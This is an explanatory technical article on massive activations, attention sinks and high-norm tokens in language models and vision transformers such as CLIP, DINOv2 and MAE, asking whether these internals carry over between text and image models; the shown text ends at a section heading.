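# Massive activations in vision transformers, and whether transformer internals transfer between language and images

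## What is a massive activation, and what would it mean for transformer internals to transfer?

A massive activation is a number inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, that is at least roughly a thousand times larger than a typical number around it. A large language model may have fewer than ten of them among tens of millions of ordinary values, yet the model breaks down when researchers set those few to zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and also found it in some vision transformers, which process images instead of text. Whether the two cases are the same phenomenon depends on what each network computes.

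### How a transformer computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model starts by looking up a learned vector for each one. It keeps one vector per token from then on, called the hidden state, and each coordinate of that vector is called a channel. LLaMA2-7B, a language model often studied in this literature, has 4,096 channels and 32 layers.

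Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. Both compute an update from the current hidden state and add it on:

h_new = h_old + F(h_old)

The hidden state at any depth is the starting vector plus every update so far. If a block adds 2,000 to one channel, that 2,000 stays through later layers until another block adds roughly −2,000.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention block has several heads, and each head multiplies every token's hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. The head turns the scores into weights and returns the weighted sum of the values:

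Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here d_k is the number of entries in a key vector, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with d_k. Softmax replaces each score s with eˢ and divides by the total for that query, so the weights are positive and sum to one. This full weight must be distributed among the tokens even when none of them holds anything relevant to the query.

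The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It projects the hidden state into a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. The Llama family of language models computes two wide projections and multiplies them channel by channel, while the standard vision transformer computes one and passes it through a smooth threshold function called GELU. This difference matters for any claim that both architectures produce massive activations in the same way.

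The remaining ingredient is normalisation. Vaswani and colleagues rescaled the hidden state itself after every block. Most current language models, like the standard vision transformer, use the "pre-norm" arrangement: they rescale a copy of the hidden state on its way into each block and leave the running sum alone, so very large values can survive in it. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the average over channels and divides by the standard deviation. RMSNorm, which LLaMA2 uses, skips the subtraction:

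x_i → g_i · x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

where d is the number of channels and g_i is a learned scale for each channel.

When one value is huge, this formula shrinks all the others. For example, if a token has 4,096 channels, with one at 2,622 and the rest near 0.2, the root mean square is about 2,622 / √4,096, or 41. Dividing by 41 reduces the large value to 64 and the others to about 0.005, so the next block receives almost no information about the word the token stood for. Sun and colleagues saw this in LLaMA2-7B, where two unrelated tokens had nearly identical vectors after normalisation because both carried massive activations.

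### From words to image patches

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer to images with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer cuts the image into equal squares, flattens each square into a list of pixel values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix to get a patch token. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² patches. A 224 × 224 image with 14-pixel patches therefore gives 16 × 16, or 256, patch tokens, each computed from 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels in three colours).

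The model also adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position, and puts an extra token at the front, called [CLS], that doesn't represent any part of the image. [CLS] gathers information through attention, and its final hidden state serves as a summary of the whole image for tasks such as classification.

The larger difference from a language model is the direction of attention. A language model learns to predict the next token, so a mask sets the attention scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, while every later token can attend to it. Sun and colleagues suggest that massive activations in language models so often appear on the first token because it is the only one available to every prediction. A vision transformer has no such mask, so every patch can attend to every other patch, and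 no patch is "first" in the same sense. If massive activations appear on particular patches, something other than the order of the sequence has to explain why.

Vision transformers also differ from language models, and from one another, in what they learn to do. Three training methods come up again and again:

- CLIP, from Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images with accompanying text. Within each batch, training pulls the vectors of an image and its own text together and pushes the mismatched pairs apart.
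- DINOv2, from Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, uses no text or labels, and trains a "student" network to match the outputs of a "teacher" whose weights are a moving average of the student's own. The student has to match the teacher's [CLS] output on a different crop of the same image, and the teacher's patch outputs at places where the student's input is masked.
- MAE, short for masked autoencoder, from He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hides a large share of the patches, typically 75%, and runs the encoder only on those that remain. A small decoder then reconstructs the missing pixels, and after training the researchers throw the decoder away.

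### The criterion for a massive activation

Sun and colleagues offer what they call a "loose but broad" definition. A value counts as a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. They take that median over all the tokens at a layer, so "hidden state" here means the whole grid of tokens by channels. These are the five largest magnitudes they report for three language models, with each value's multiple of the median added in brackets:

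| Rank | LLaMA2-7B (median 0.2) | LLaMA2-13B (median 0.4) | Mixtral-8x7B (median 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2622.0 (13,110×) | 1264.0 (3,160×) | 7100.0 (23,667×) |
| 2 | 1547.0 (7,735×) | 781.0 (1,953×) | 5296.0 (17,653×) |
| 3 | 802.0 (4,010×) | 51.0 (128×) | 1014.5 (3,382×) |
| 4 | 477.3 (2,387×) | 50.5 (126×) | 467.8 (1,559×) |
| 5 | 156.9 (785×) | 47.1 (118×) | 302.8 (1,009×) |

In LLaMA2-7B, the top four values easily meet both criteria. The fifth, 156.9, exceeds the floor of 100 but is only about 785 times the median, and whether that counts as "around 1,000" is a judgment call. The ratio is also approximate, since a median printed as 0.2 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so the true ratio is between about 630 and 1,050. Sun and colleagues count at most four massive activations in this model.

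The number of massive activations counted in LLaMA2-13B hardly depends on the threshold, because the magnitudes drop from 781 straight to 51. The count for Mixtral-8x7B depends more on the threshold because its values decrease gradually, and the tenth largest is still 182.8, or 609 times the median.

Another weakness of the floor of 100 is that it depends on the scale of the hidden states, which can differ between text and image models. Suppose we multiplied a pre-norm transformer's starting vectors and the output of every block by ten. Every hidden state would be ten times larger, but normalisation would cancel the factor before each block and before the final prediction, so the model would give the same answers. However, a value of 20 would become 200 and pass the floor. Its ratio to the median would stay the same, so the ratio is the more reliable part of the definition for comparing models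 whose hidden states have different scales.

### Three terms that people confuse with it

A massive activation is a very large value in one channel at one token, while an outlier feature is a channel that is large at many tokens. The term "outlier feature" comes from *LLM.int8()* (2022), a paper on running language models with 8-bit numbers, where a few large channels can ruin the precision of everything else. Sun and colleagues applied that paper's definition to 100 text sequences. They counted a channel as an outlier feature if, in over 90 of the sequences, its magnitude exceeded 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6% of the tokens. They found 10 such channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these channels held massive activations, so the two phenomena are distinct in practice, at least in these two models.

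A high-norm token is one whose whole vector has a large norm (the square root of the sum of its squared channels). Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied these tokens in the largest DINOv2 model in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. Most patch tokens had a norm between 0 and 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150, which they chose as the cutoff after looking at the distribution.

A token's norm does not show how its values are spread over the channels. That DINOv2 model has 1,536 channels, so a token with a value of about 3.8 in every channel has a norm of 3.8 × √1,536, or about 150. This puts it right at the cutoff with no value near 100. A token can also have a massive activation and fall below the cutoff. If the median for the layer and the token's other values are all near 0.1, a single value of 101 meets the criterion for a massive activation, but the token's norm is only about 101. High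 norms and massive activations often coincide in practice, because a value in the hundreds makes any vector long, but a paper that reports only norms has not shown that a model has massive activations.

Later papers have also used "high-norm" as a relative term. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the top 2% of tokens by norm in each model. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) takes the top 2.37% at layer 8 of the small DINOv2 model, the percentage that Darcet and colleagues measured in the largest one. A percentile cutoff always returns some tokens, whether or not they form a separate group. They may not in the small model, because Darcet and colleagues found outlying norms only in the three largest of the six sizes they examined, and Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in the small one. Results about "high-norm tokens"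 from the two 2026 papers may therefore concern different things.

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content warrants. The name comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). A surprisingly small increase in a token's attention score can create one. If 257 tokens have equal scores, softmax gives each a weight of about 0.4%. Raising one token's score by 8 increases its weight to about 92%.

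*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, defines a sink as a token whose total attention from all the others is more than τ times the average total. The token must also carry little information, because an informative token may deserve heavy attention. The survey cites 1,000 as a typical value of τ, which is too high for an ordinary vision transformer. Each token distributes exactly one unit of attention, so the average total is always one, and in a sequence of 257 tokens no token can receive more than 257. No token could then count as a sink, however uneven the attention, so the threshold has to be lower for shorter sequences.

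Sinks and massive activations tend to occur at the same tokens, and some authors treat one as the cause of the other. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), for instance, describes sinks as a consequence of massive activations. But sinks can remain without massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed how language models normalise their hidden states, which suppressed the massive activations but left the sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a similar result for a modification that weakens the training signal passing back through the value vectors. So a picture of an image model's attention concentrating on one background patch is evidence of a sink, but finding out whether a massive activation accompanies it requires looking at the hidden state.

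### Four senses of "transfer"

The claim that transformer internals transfer between language and images can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Transfer may mean that the same phenomenon occurs in both language and vision models. Showing this requires applying the same measurement to both kinds of model, over many inputs and several model sizes, and reporting the models in which nothing is found. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* lists five regularities of massive activations in language models: they appear only in intermediate layers, in few channels, and at few tokens; the affected channels spike together; and the ratios between those channels' values stay almost fixed. A vision transformer that reproduced all five would resemble a language model much more closely than one that only passed the threshold by containing a value above 100.

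A stronger claim is that massive activations have the same function in language and image models, which researchers can test by changing the activations. In language models, Sun and colleagues overwrite the massive activations at the layer where they first appear, either with zeros or with each activation's average over many inputs, then run the rest of the computation and measure how much performance drops. As a control, they zero an equal number of ordinary values. If an image model also fails with zeros but works normally with averages, then both networks need the value to be present but don't need it to vary with the input. They could still use that constant for different purposes, so the case for a shared function would be stronger if researchers could also trace the value into the attention blocks and find the same effect there.

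Language and vision transformers would share a mechanism if their massive activations arose through the same chain of causes. Showing this requires finding the block that produces the activation, the weights responsible, and the property of a token's hidden state that triggers them. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the massive activations to the fourth of 64 blocks, which they call a step-up block. Attention and feed-forward blocks alternate, so this is the feed-forward block of the second layer. This agrees with the earlier paper, where the values first appeared in the output of layer 2. A vision transformer would need the same kind of trace, ideally with a test showing that editing the suspected weights or neurons makes the massive activation disappear. A shared phenomenon or function would not be enough to establish a shared mechanism, since a large value can come from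 one block in a single step or from many blocks adding to the same channel.

Finally, transfer can mean that weights or representations learned in one domain can be reused in the other. Such reuse need not involve massive activations, and two models could both have massive activations even if neither could use the other's weights. The test for weights is to freeze layers trained on text, run image tokens through them, and compare the results with those from frozen random layers of the same shape. Without that comparison, a good result might be due entirely to the newly trained parts that convert the image into suitable inputs.

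To test whether representations transfer, researchers can give an image model a set of pictures and a language model the matching captions, then check whether items that are close together in one model are also close together in the other more often than they would be if the pairs were shuffled. The choice of image model matters because CLIP's image encoder learned from text, so its agreement with a language model may just reflect that training. Agreement between a language model and DINOv2 or MAE would be much more informative, because neither image model learned from text.

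## What do massive activations do in language models?

Massive activations in language models hardly change from one text to the next, and later attention blocks use them to add a nearly fixed vector to every token. Researchers largely agree on how this works in a trained model, but disagree about why training produces such large values and whether attention sinks depend on them.

### Where they sit

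Sun and colleagues ran language models on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each and recorded the hidden state after every layer. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 4,096 channels, the massive activations were always in channels 1415 and 2533. They occurred at the first token and at the first period or newline. Most texts therefore produce four, and a text without a period or newline produces two.

In other models, massive activations appear in other channels and sometimes at other tokens. LLaMA2-13B has them in channels 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token. Mixtral-8x7B has them in channels 2070 and 3398, at the first token, at delimiters, and at some words like "and" and "of". In LLaMA2-70B they can also occur at numerals like "2", though only in some contexts, such as dates. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions mostly doesn't change their positions and values.

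Sun and colleagues suggest that the model can store a constant at delimiters and words like "of" with little loss, because these tokens carry little meaning. They also suggest that the activations don't appear in the first layers because the model first has to pass the token's meaning to other positions. Both ideas fit where the activations appeared, but they didn't test either one.

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear all at once at layer 2, and their values stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. They appear at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B and at layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B.

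### Setting them to zero, and to their average

Over the 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. Each standard deviation is about 5.5% of the average's magnitude, compared with about 1% in LLaMA2-13B. Ordinary activations vary far more relative to their size.

To find out whether the models use these near-constant values, Sun and colleagues overwrote them with zeros or averages. They measured accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks and perplexity on three collections of text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text: a perplexity of 5.47 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.47 equally likely tokens. These are the accuracies and the perplexities on one of the collections, WikiText:

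| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the massive activations destroys both models' performance. Random guessing would average about 40% on these tasks, since three of them offer two choices and the other two usually offer four. When Sun and colleagues instead zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, performance didn't drop.

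Together, the two interventions suggest that massive activations act as a constant that the model relies on. Zeroing them breaks the model, so they must be doing something, and replacing them with their averages is harmless, so they are unlikely to carry vital information about the text. Sun and colleagues therefore call them biases, like the constant b in a linear layer, y = Wx + b.

Perplexity and average accuracy could miss a small effect of the remaining 5.5% variation on rare inputs. Also, zeroing the activations shows what a trained model relies on, which may differ from what a language model needs. Researchers have since trained models that predict text equally well with much smaller activations.

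### How they become a constant in the attention output

As in the earlier example with one large value, normalisation shrinks a token's other channels before the attention block receives them. LLaMA2-7B has two large channels, so suppose that a token has 2,600 in one, 1,500 in another and 0.2 in the remaining 4,094. Leaving out the learned scales, RMSNorm divides every channel by

√((2,600² + 1,500² + 4,094 × 0.2²) / 4,096) ≈ 46.9

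The two large entries become about 55.4 and 32.0, and each of the others becomes about 0.004. A token with 0.2 in every channel has a root mean square of 0.2, so each of its entries becomes 1. The first token's ordinary channels are therefore about 235 times smaller when they reach the attention block than they would be without the two large entries.

The normalised sizes of the large values depend almost entirely on the ratio between them. If the values were 260 and 150, they would still become 55.4 and 32.0, and the rest would become 0.04. LLaMA2-7B seems to keep that ratio fixed. If its two largest magnitudes, 2,622 and 1,547, belong to the first token and the next two, 802 and 477.3, belong to a period or newline, the ratios are 1.69 and 1.68. The values at the two tokens differ more than threefold, but they normalise to 55.1 and 32.5 at the first token and 55.0 and 32.7 at the period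 or newline.

Each attention head then multiplies the normalised vector by its key matrix. Since only two entries are large, the key is approximately

k ≈ 55.4 × (row a of W_K) + 32.0 × (row b of W_K)

where a and b are the two channels (the signs of the activations carry over). Nothing in this expression depends on the text, so every token with massive activations gets nearly the same key. The same argument applies to its value vector.

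Whether a head forms an attention sink depends on its queries. Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that sinks develop in heads where the queries of ordinary tokens are closer to this fixed key than to ordinary keys. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues saw sinks appear at layer 3, the first layer to receive massive activations as input. Most attention scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while scores for the tokens with massive activations were slightly positive, so softmax gave those tokens most of the weight.

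A head's keys must be long enough to keep the fixed key apart from the ordinary ones. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one design choice at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if some token in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30% of the attention on average, a measure from Gu, Pang and colleagues' *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2025). The share of heads with a sink was 46.0% when each key had 128 numbers and 4.1% when each had 8.

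To see what the sinks contribute, Sun and colleagues split the attention output at each token k into two sums:

output_k = Σ_(i in C) p_ki v_i + Σ_(i not in C) p_ki v_i

Here p_ki is the attention that token k pays to token i, v_i is the value vector of token i, and C is the set of tokens with massive activations. For the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", C contains "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was almost identical for every token k and, within a given layer, very similar across inputs. The attention block therefore adds a nearly constant vector to every token, even though its design includes no such constant. Sun and colleagues also found that a small GPT-2 model developed no massive activations when they gave each attention head a learned key and value that could supply this vector.

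This constant lets a head do very little when it has nothing useful to add. If 95% of its attention goes to the first token, only 5% is left for information from other tokens. The constant also tends to be small. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) found in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that the first token's value vector is usually much shorter than those of the tokens just after it.

The constant may also make attention less able to adapt to the input because its direction is fixed, as Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. They masked some of the channels that normalisation amplifies most, which weakened the sinks without removing them. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 53.77% to 54.32% on the MMLU knowledge test and from 86.69% to 87.54% on ARC-Challenge. These gains are small, so the constant probably reduces accuracy only slightly.

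### How a single block writes them

The step-up block of LLaMA2-7B, in layer 2, uses the Llama family's feed-forward design, which is called SwiGLU:

F(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the normalised hidden state of one token and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative.

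For tokens that are about to gain massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU barely changes its input. If we leave it out, each intermediate entry is the product of two linear functions of x, so the output in channel k is a weighted sum of such products:

F_k(x) ≈ Σ_i w_ki (g_i · x)(u_i · x) = xᵀ S_k x

The vectors g_i and u_i are rows of W_gate and W_up, the w_ki are entries of W_down, and S_k is a symmetric matrix that collects all of these weights. In most channels, the eigenvalues of S_k are all modest. In the channels with massive activations, one eigenvalue λ_k is far larger than the rest. Let s be its eigenvector, with length one. Ignoring the other eigenvalues gives

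F_k(x) ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

RMSNorm gives every x a length of √d, where d is the number of channels. If θ is the angle between x and s, then s · x = √d cos θ, and therefore

F_k(x) ≈ λ_k d cos² θ

The March 2026 preprint gives this last expression as λ√d cos θ, without the squares. With 4,096 channels and a cosine of 0.5, the printed version multiplies λ by 32 instead of 1,024.

The formula shows how one block can single out a few tokens. If λ_k is 2.5, the block adds 2.5 × 4,096 × 0.25 = 2,560 to channel k for a token with a cosine of 0.5. For a vector in a random direction, cos² θ is 1/4,096 on average, so the block adds only about 2.5. This second number is rough because SiLU may change its input a lot for an ordinary token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call the block a "directional quadratic amplifier".

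They also found that the affected channels share nearly the same direction s. A token that aligns with s therefore gets large values in all of these channels, and the ratio between two channels equals the ratio of their eigenvalues. A change in cos² θ scales the channels by the same factor, which would also explain why the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B both vary by 5.5%.

The first token attends only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, these maps turn the first token towards s. When they placed each token in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary at the start of the sequence, 31,887 of the 32,000 developed massive activations there. Most of the 113 exceptions were rare characters that the model had hardly seen in training. The same tokens rarely developed massive activations in later positions.

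Their explanation for delimiters is similar. The early normalisation amplifies the embeddings of periods and newlines, which leads many heads to make these tokens attend mostly to themselves. As a result, they go through much the same maps as a first token. This seems right, but it doesn't obviously explain why only the first period or newline in a text gets massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.

Normalisation also contributes to the amplification itself. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues traced the jump to layer 7, where the learned scales of the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block enlarge the first token much more than the others. They conclude that the feed-forward block is the main source of the jump and that normalisation regulates its size. This is compatible with the quadratic formula, in which Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the learned scales into the weight matrices.

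Near the end of LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward block of layer 31 removes the massive activations by adding values of about the same size but opposite sign. Other models remove them in one or a few late blocks, some of which are attention blocks.

Neither massive activations nor their abrupt rise requires SwiGLU. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their 7B model with single-projection GELU feed-forward blocks, the largest activation still rose in a single step, reaching 3,369, compared with 3,818 for SwiGLU. It reached 688 with purely linear feed-forward blocks and 637 with attention blocks in place of all the feed-forward blocks, but in both cases it built up gradually over many layers. An abrupt jump in a model with GELU, such as a standard vision transformer, would therefore need a different derivation from the one above.

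### Why training produces them, and whether sinks need them

The normalisation example doesn't explain why models learn values as large as 2,600 and 1,500, when 260 and 150 would give the attention block almost the same input.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues think that the size has no particular purpose. Pre-norm lets large values build up, and the model then makes use of them. *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* (2026), the version of their paper accepted at the machine learning conference ICML, describes the overlap between massive activations and sinks as "largely an architectural artifact". Their evidence comes from changing the design or the training of the 7B model:

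| Change to the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on the output of each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys on the way into attention | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

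An extra RMSNorm on each block's output stops the block from adding thousands to a channel in one step, because no entry the norm produces can exceed √4,096, or 64, before the learned scales are applied. DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so one large channel can't shrink the others, and a massive activation would no longer turn the token into a constant. All three changes to normalisation greatly reduced the largest activation without making predictions worse, but at least 42% of heads still had a sink.

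This is good evidence that sinks can form without massive activations. However, 520 and 153 are both above the floor of 100, and the comparison doesn't include the medians, so it is unclear whether either value still counts as massive.

In the run without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the largest activation more than tripled, but attention sinks became rarer and predictions slightly worse. This fits the idea that the size of the activations is incidental.

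Chen and colleagues think the size does have a purpose, but during training. Training adjusts a network's weights using gradients, which measure how the prediction error would change with each number in the network. Computing them means working backwards through the layers. In one attention head, the gradient for the value vector of token s is

∇v_s = Σ_t a_ts g_t

where a_ts is the attention that token t pays to token s, and g_t is the gradient at the head's output for token t. The weights that carry a token's value forward to other tokens also carry their gradients back to it.

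Suppose 2,048 tokens each give half of their attention to the first token. The weights in the first token's gradient sum then add up to about 1,024, while those for the other tokens add up to about 0.5 on average. Any component the gradients g_t share grows about 1,024-fold at the first token, while components that differ at random partly cancel and grow only about 23-fold, or √(2,048 × 0.5²). Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. In small models they trained and in four released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions.

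Large activations would weaken this gradient on its way back through RMSNorm. Chen and colleagues prove that RMSNorm can multiply the size of a gradient by at most

max |g_i| / RMS(x)

where the g_i here are the learned scales of the normalisation. For the token with 2,600 and 1,500, the root mean square is 46.9, so this limit is about 235 times lower than for a token with 0.2 in every channel. With 260 and 150, the root mean square would be only 4.7 and the limit ten times higher. So even though the extra size makes almost no difference going forward, it makes a large one going backward.

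The bound doesn't show that training would produce large activations for this reason. Training reduces prediction error, and a smaller gradient at the first token isn't part of that goal. Most of the case therefore rests on an intervention called V-scale, which replaces each value vector v with

v̂ = v × |v|² / (|v|² + C)

where C is a learned positive number. Short value vectors, like those at sinks, shrink a lot, and so do the gradients that pass back through them. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale lowered the median gradient ratio at the first token from about 40.3 to 5.6. The sinks remained but the massive activations became much smaller, and the same happened with 1 billion parameters. The larger model predicted text as well as before. It also coped much better with a coarse form of 8-bit rounding that reduced the ordinary model's accuracy at retrieving facts from long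 texts to nearly zero.

V-scale changes both the gradients and the forward computation, so Chen and colleagues trained a 0.3-billion-parameter control that kept the ordinary forward computation. Changing only the gradients also suppressed massive activations and left substantial attention sinks. The control has the same pre-norm design as the ordinary model, so pre-norm seems to permit massive activations but not to be enough to produce them.

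However, Chen and colleagues tested V-scale only on models with up to 1 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that the data, the optimiser and numerical precision may also matter. The formula for ∇v_s holds with or without a causal mask, but they didn't test any models without one.

The last row of the table above doesn't yet count against Chen and colleagues' account. If sinks create the pressure that produces massive activations, a model with few sinks shouldn't have an activation of 38,470. But the sink measure covers only the first 64 positions, and this model had no training loss on roughly the first thousand. Later tokens might attend heavily to the first token without affecting the measure. Testing the account on this model would require measuring sinks at long range.

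*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026), also from ICML, proposes that massive activations and sinks both limit how much attention mixes tokens. Sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, since attention that goes to the first token doesn't go to the others. Massive activations reduce mixing between the sink token and the rest. In the supporting experiment, sinks return after the sink token's value vector is removed, even when massive activations are completely suppressed.

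The normalisation example suggests why this might happen. A token that gives 90% of its attention to the first token takes in 90% of that token's value vector. If the vector described the first word, every later token would pick up some of that word's meaning. Massive activations prevent this by shrinking the channels that describe the word to about 0.004. On this account, sinks depend on massive activations only when nothing else keeps the word's meaning out of later tokens. A sink without a value vector has no meaning to pass on, so it doesn't need them.

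*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano et al., 2026) extends the idea to all of a model's layers. It proposes that language models mix tokens broadly in early layers, mix little in the middle layers while compressing their representations, and refine the result in late layers, with massive activations controlling the middle phase. Massive activations can cause this compression because they dominate the total squared length of the hidden states. In a text with 1,000 ordinary tokens whose channels are all around 0.2, a single token with two channels at 2,600 and 1,500 accounts for 98% of that total, so almost all of it lies along one direction. Massive activations also appear in early layers and disappear near the end, which fits the proposed phases.

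The mixing account and the results of Sun, Canziani and colleagues conflict over gates, which are extra multipliers that let a model reduce the output of attention. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* claims to explain why gates remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues gave each head a gate that depended on the current hidden state, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, and the largest activation fell to 186. With gates that did not depend on the input, 41.3% of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 1,884. The disagreement may come from testing different gate designs.

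## Which vision transformers have massive activations?

Some image encoders have massive activations and others have none. Sun and colleagues tested 25 language models and mention none without massive activations. Among vision transformers, they found them in the large CLIP and DINOv2 models but not in an MAE model of the same size. Later papers cover many more encoders, but most measure the norms of whole tokens, which only partly shows which models have massive activations.

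### The first survey

Vision transformers come in standard sizes. ViT-S (small) has 12 layers and 384 channels, ViT-B (base) has 12 layers and 768 channels, and ViT-L (large) has 24 layers and 1,024 channels. The largest DINOv2 model, ViT-G (giant), has 40 layers and 1,536 channels. Sun and colleagues examined 13 models: two sizes of CLIP, three of MAE, four of DINOv2, and the same four sizes of DINOv2 trained with register tokens, which are extra tokens that don't stand for any part of the image.

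The three ViT-L models were compared using the hidden state after the second-to-last layer. In CLIP and DINOv2, fewer than four activations were far larger than the rest. They were always in the same few channels, as in language models, but the patches that held them changed from image to image. Over 1,000 images, the values of these activations stayed close to their averages.

MAE ViT-L had no massive activations. Instead, its channel 927 was large at every token, which makes it more like an outlier feature. A channel like this can't create an attention sink in the way that a massive activation does. If it adds roughly the same vector c to every token's key, the score between a query q and token j becomes

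q · (k_j + c) = q · k_j + q · c

The last term adds the same amount to the score for every j, which doesn't change the softmax output. A massive activation changes the keys of only a few tokens, so its effect doesn't cancel.

MAE ViT-B and DINOv2 ViT-S had no massive activations either. In the models that did have them, they appeared at much later layers than in language models. In CLIP ViT-L they started at layer 13 of 24. In DINOv2 ViT-L they also started late and were gone from the output of the final layer.

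### High-norm tokens

Darcet and colleagues had already found something similar in 2023, while studying why DINOv2 did poorly with a method that finds objects in images without labels. The method worked well with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. DINOv2's attention maps had isolated bright spots, often in the background, and the tokens there had about ten times the usual norm at the model's output.

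In the giant DINOv2 model, the output norms of tokens formed two separate groups. About 2.37% of tokens had norms above the cutoff of 150, or about six patches in a 256-patch image. These tokens began to separate from the others around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Only ViT-L and the two larger model sizes had such tokens.

Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours after the model had turned the pixels into tokens, but before any attention. The patches that later got high norms were very similar to their neighbours, as in a uniform background. High-norm tokens were also more common near the borders of images, which they attributed to people placing their subject in the centre.

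The training code partly determined where high-norm tokens occurred in the official DINOv2 model. A map of their positions showed vertical stripes, which Darcet and colleagues traced to a step that shrinks the grid of position vectors from 16 × 16 to 7 × 7 without smoothing. Adding smoothing removed the stripes. So whether a patch gets a high norm doesn't depend only on its content.

They also found high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, and in DeiT-III, which learns to classify labelled images. The tokens appeared in both the base and large sizes of these models, but not in DINO.

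### Are they the same thing?

In the giant DINOv2 model, massive activations and high-norm tokens probably overlap a lot. When Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2 with four registers, the high norms disappeared from the patches and occurred only among the registers. In the giant model with registers, Sun and colleagues found massive activations at just one token, which was a register.

The match is less clear in DINOv2 ViT-L. Darcet and colleagues found outlier norms at the output of this model, while Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in the output of its final layer. The results may differ because Darcet and colleagues retrained DINOv2 for some of their experiments, or because some vectors keep a large norm after their largest values have disappeared.

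*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* describes a related mismatch in the same model. The final layer's attention map has a strong artifact at a token whose output norm is ordinary. This could be because the final attention block reads the hidden state before the layer removes the massive activation that probably causes the artifact, whereas the norm is measured afterwards. If so, studies that only measure output norms will miss some models with massive activations.

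The directions of high-norm vectors also differ between language and image models. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, collected every hidden state in LLaMA2-7B with a norm above 500, across 1,000 rows of text and all layers. The average angle between two of these vectors was only 3.1 degrees. But in DINOv2, the direction of high-norm tokens varies from layer to layer. The direction would hardly change if the same few channels dominated these tokens in fixed proportions throughout the network, so either the proportions shift with depth or a good part of the norm lies outside the massive activations.

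A direct check would list each token's largest single value and its norm for many models. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Darcet and colleagues report this.

### Which claims held up in other models

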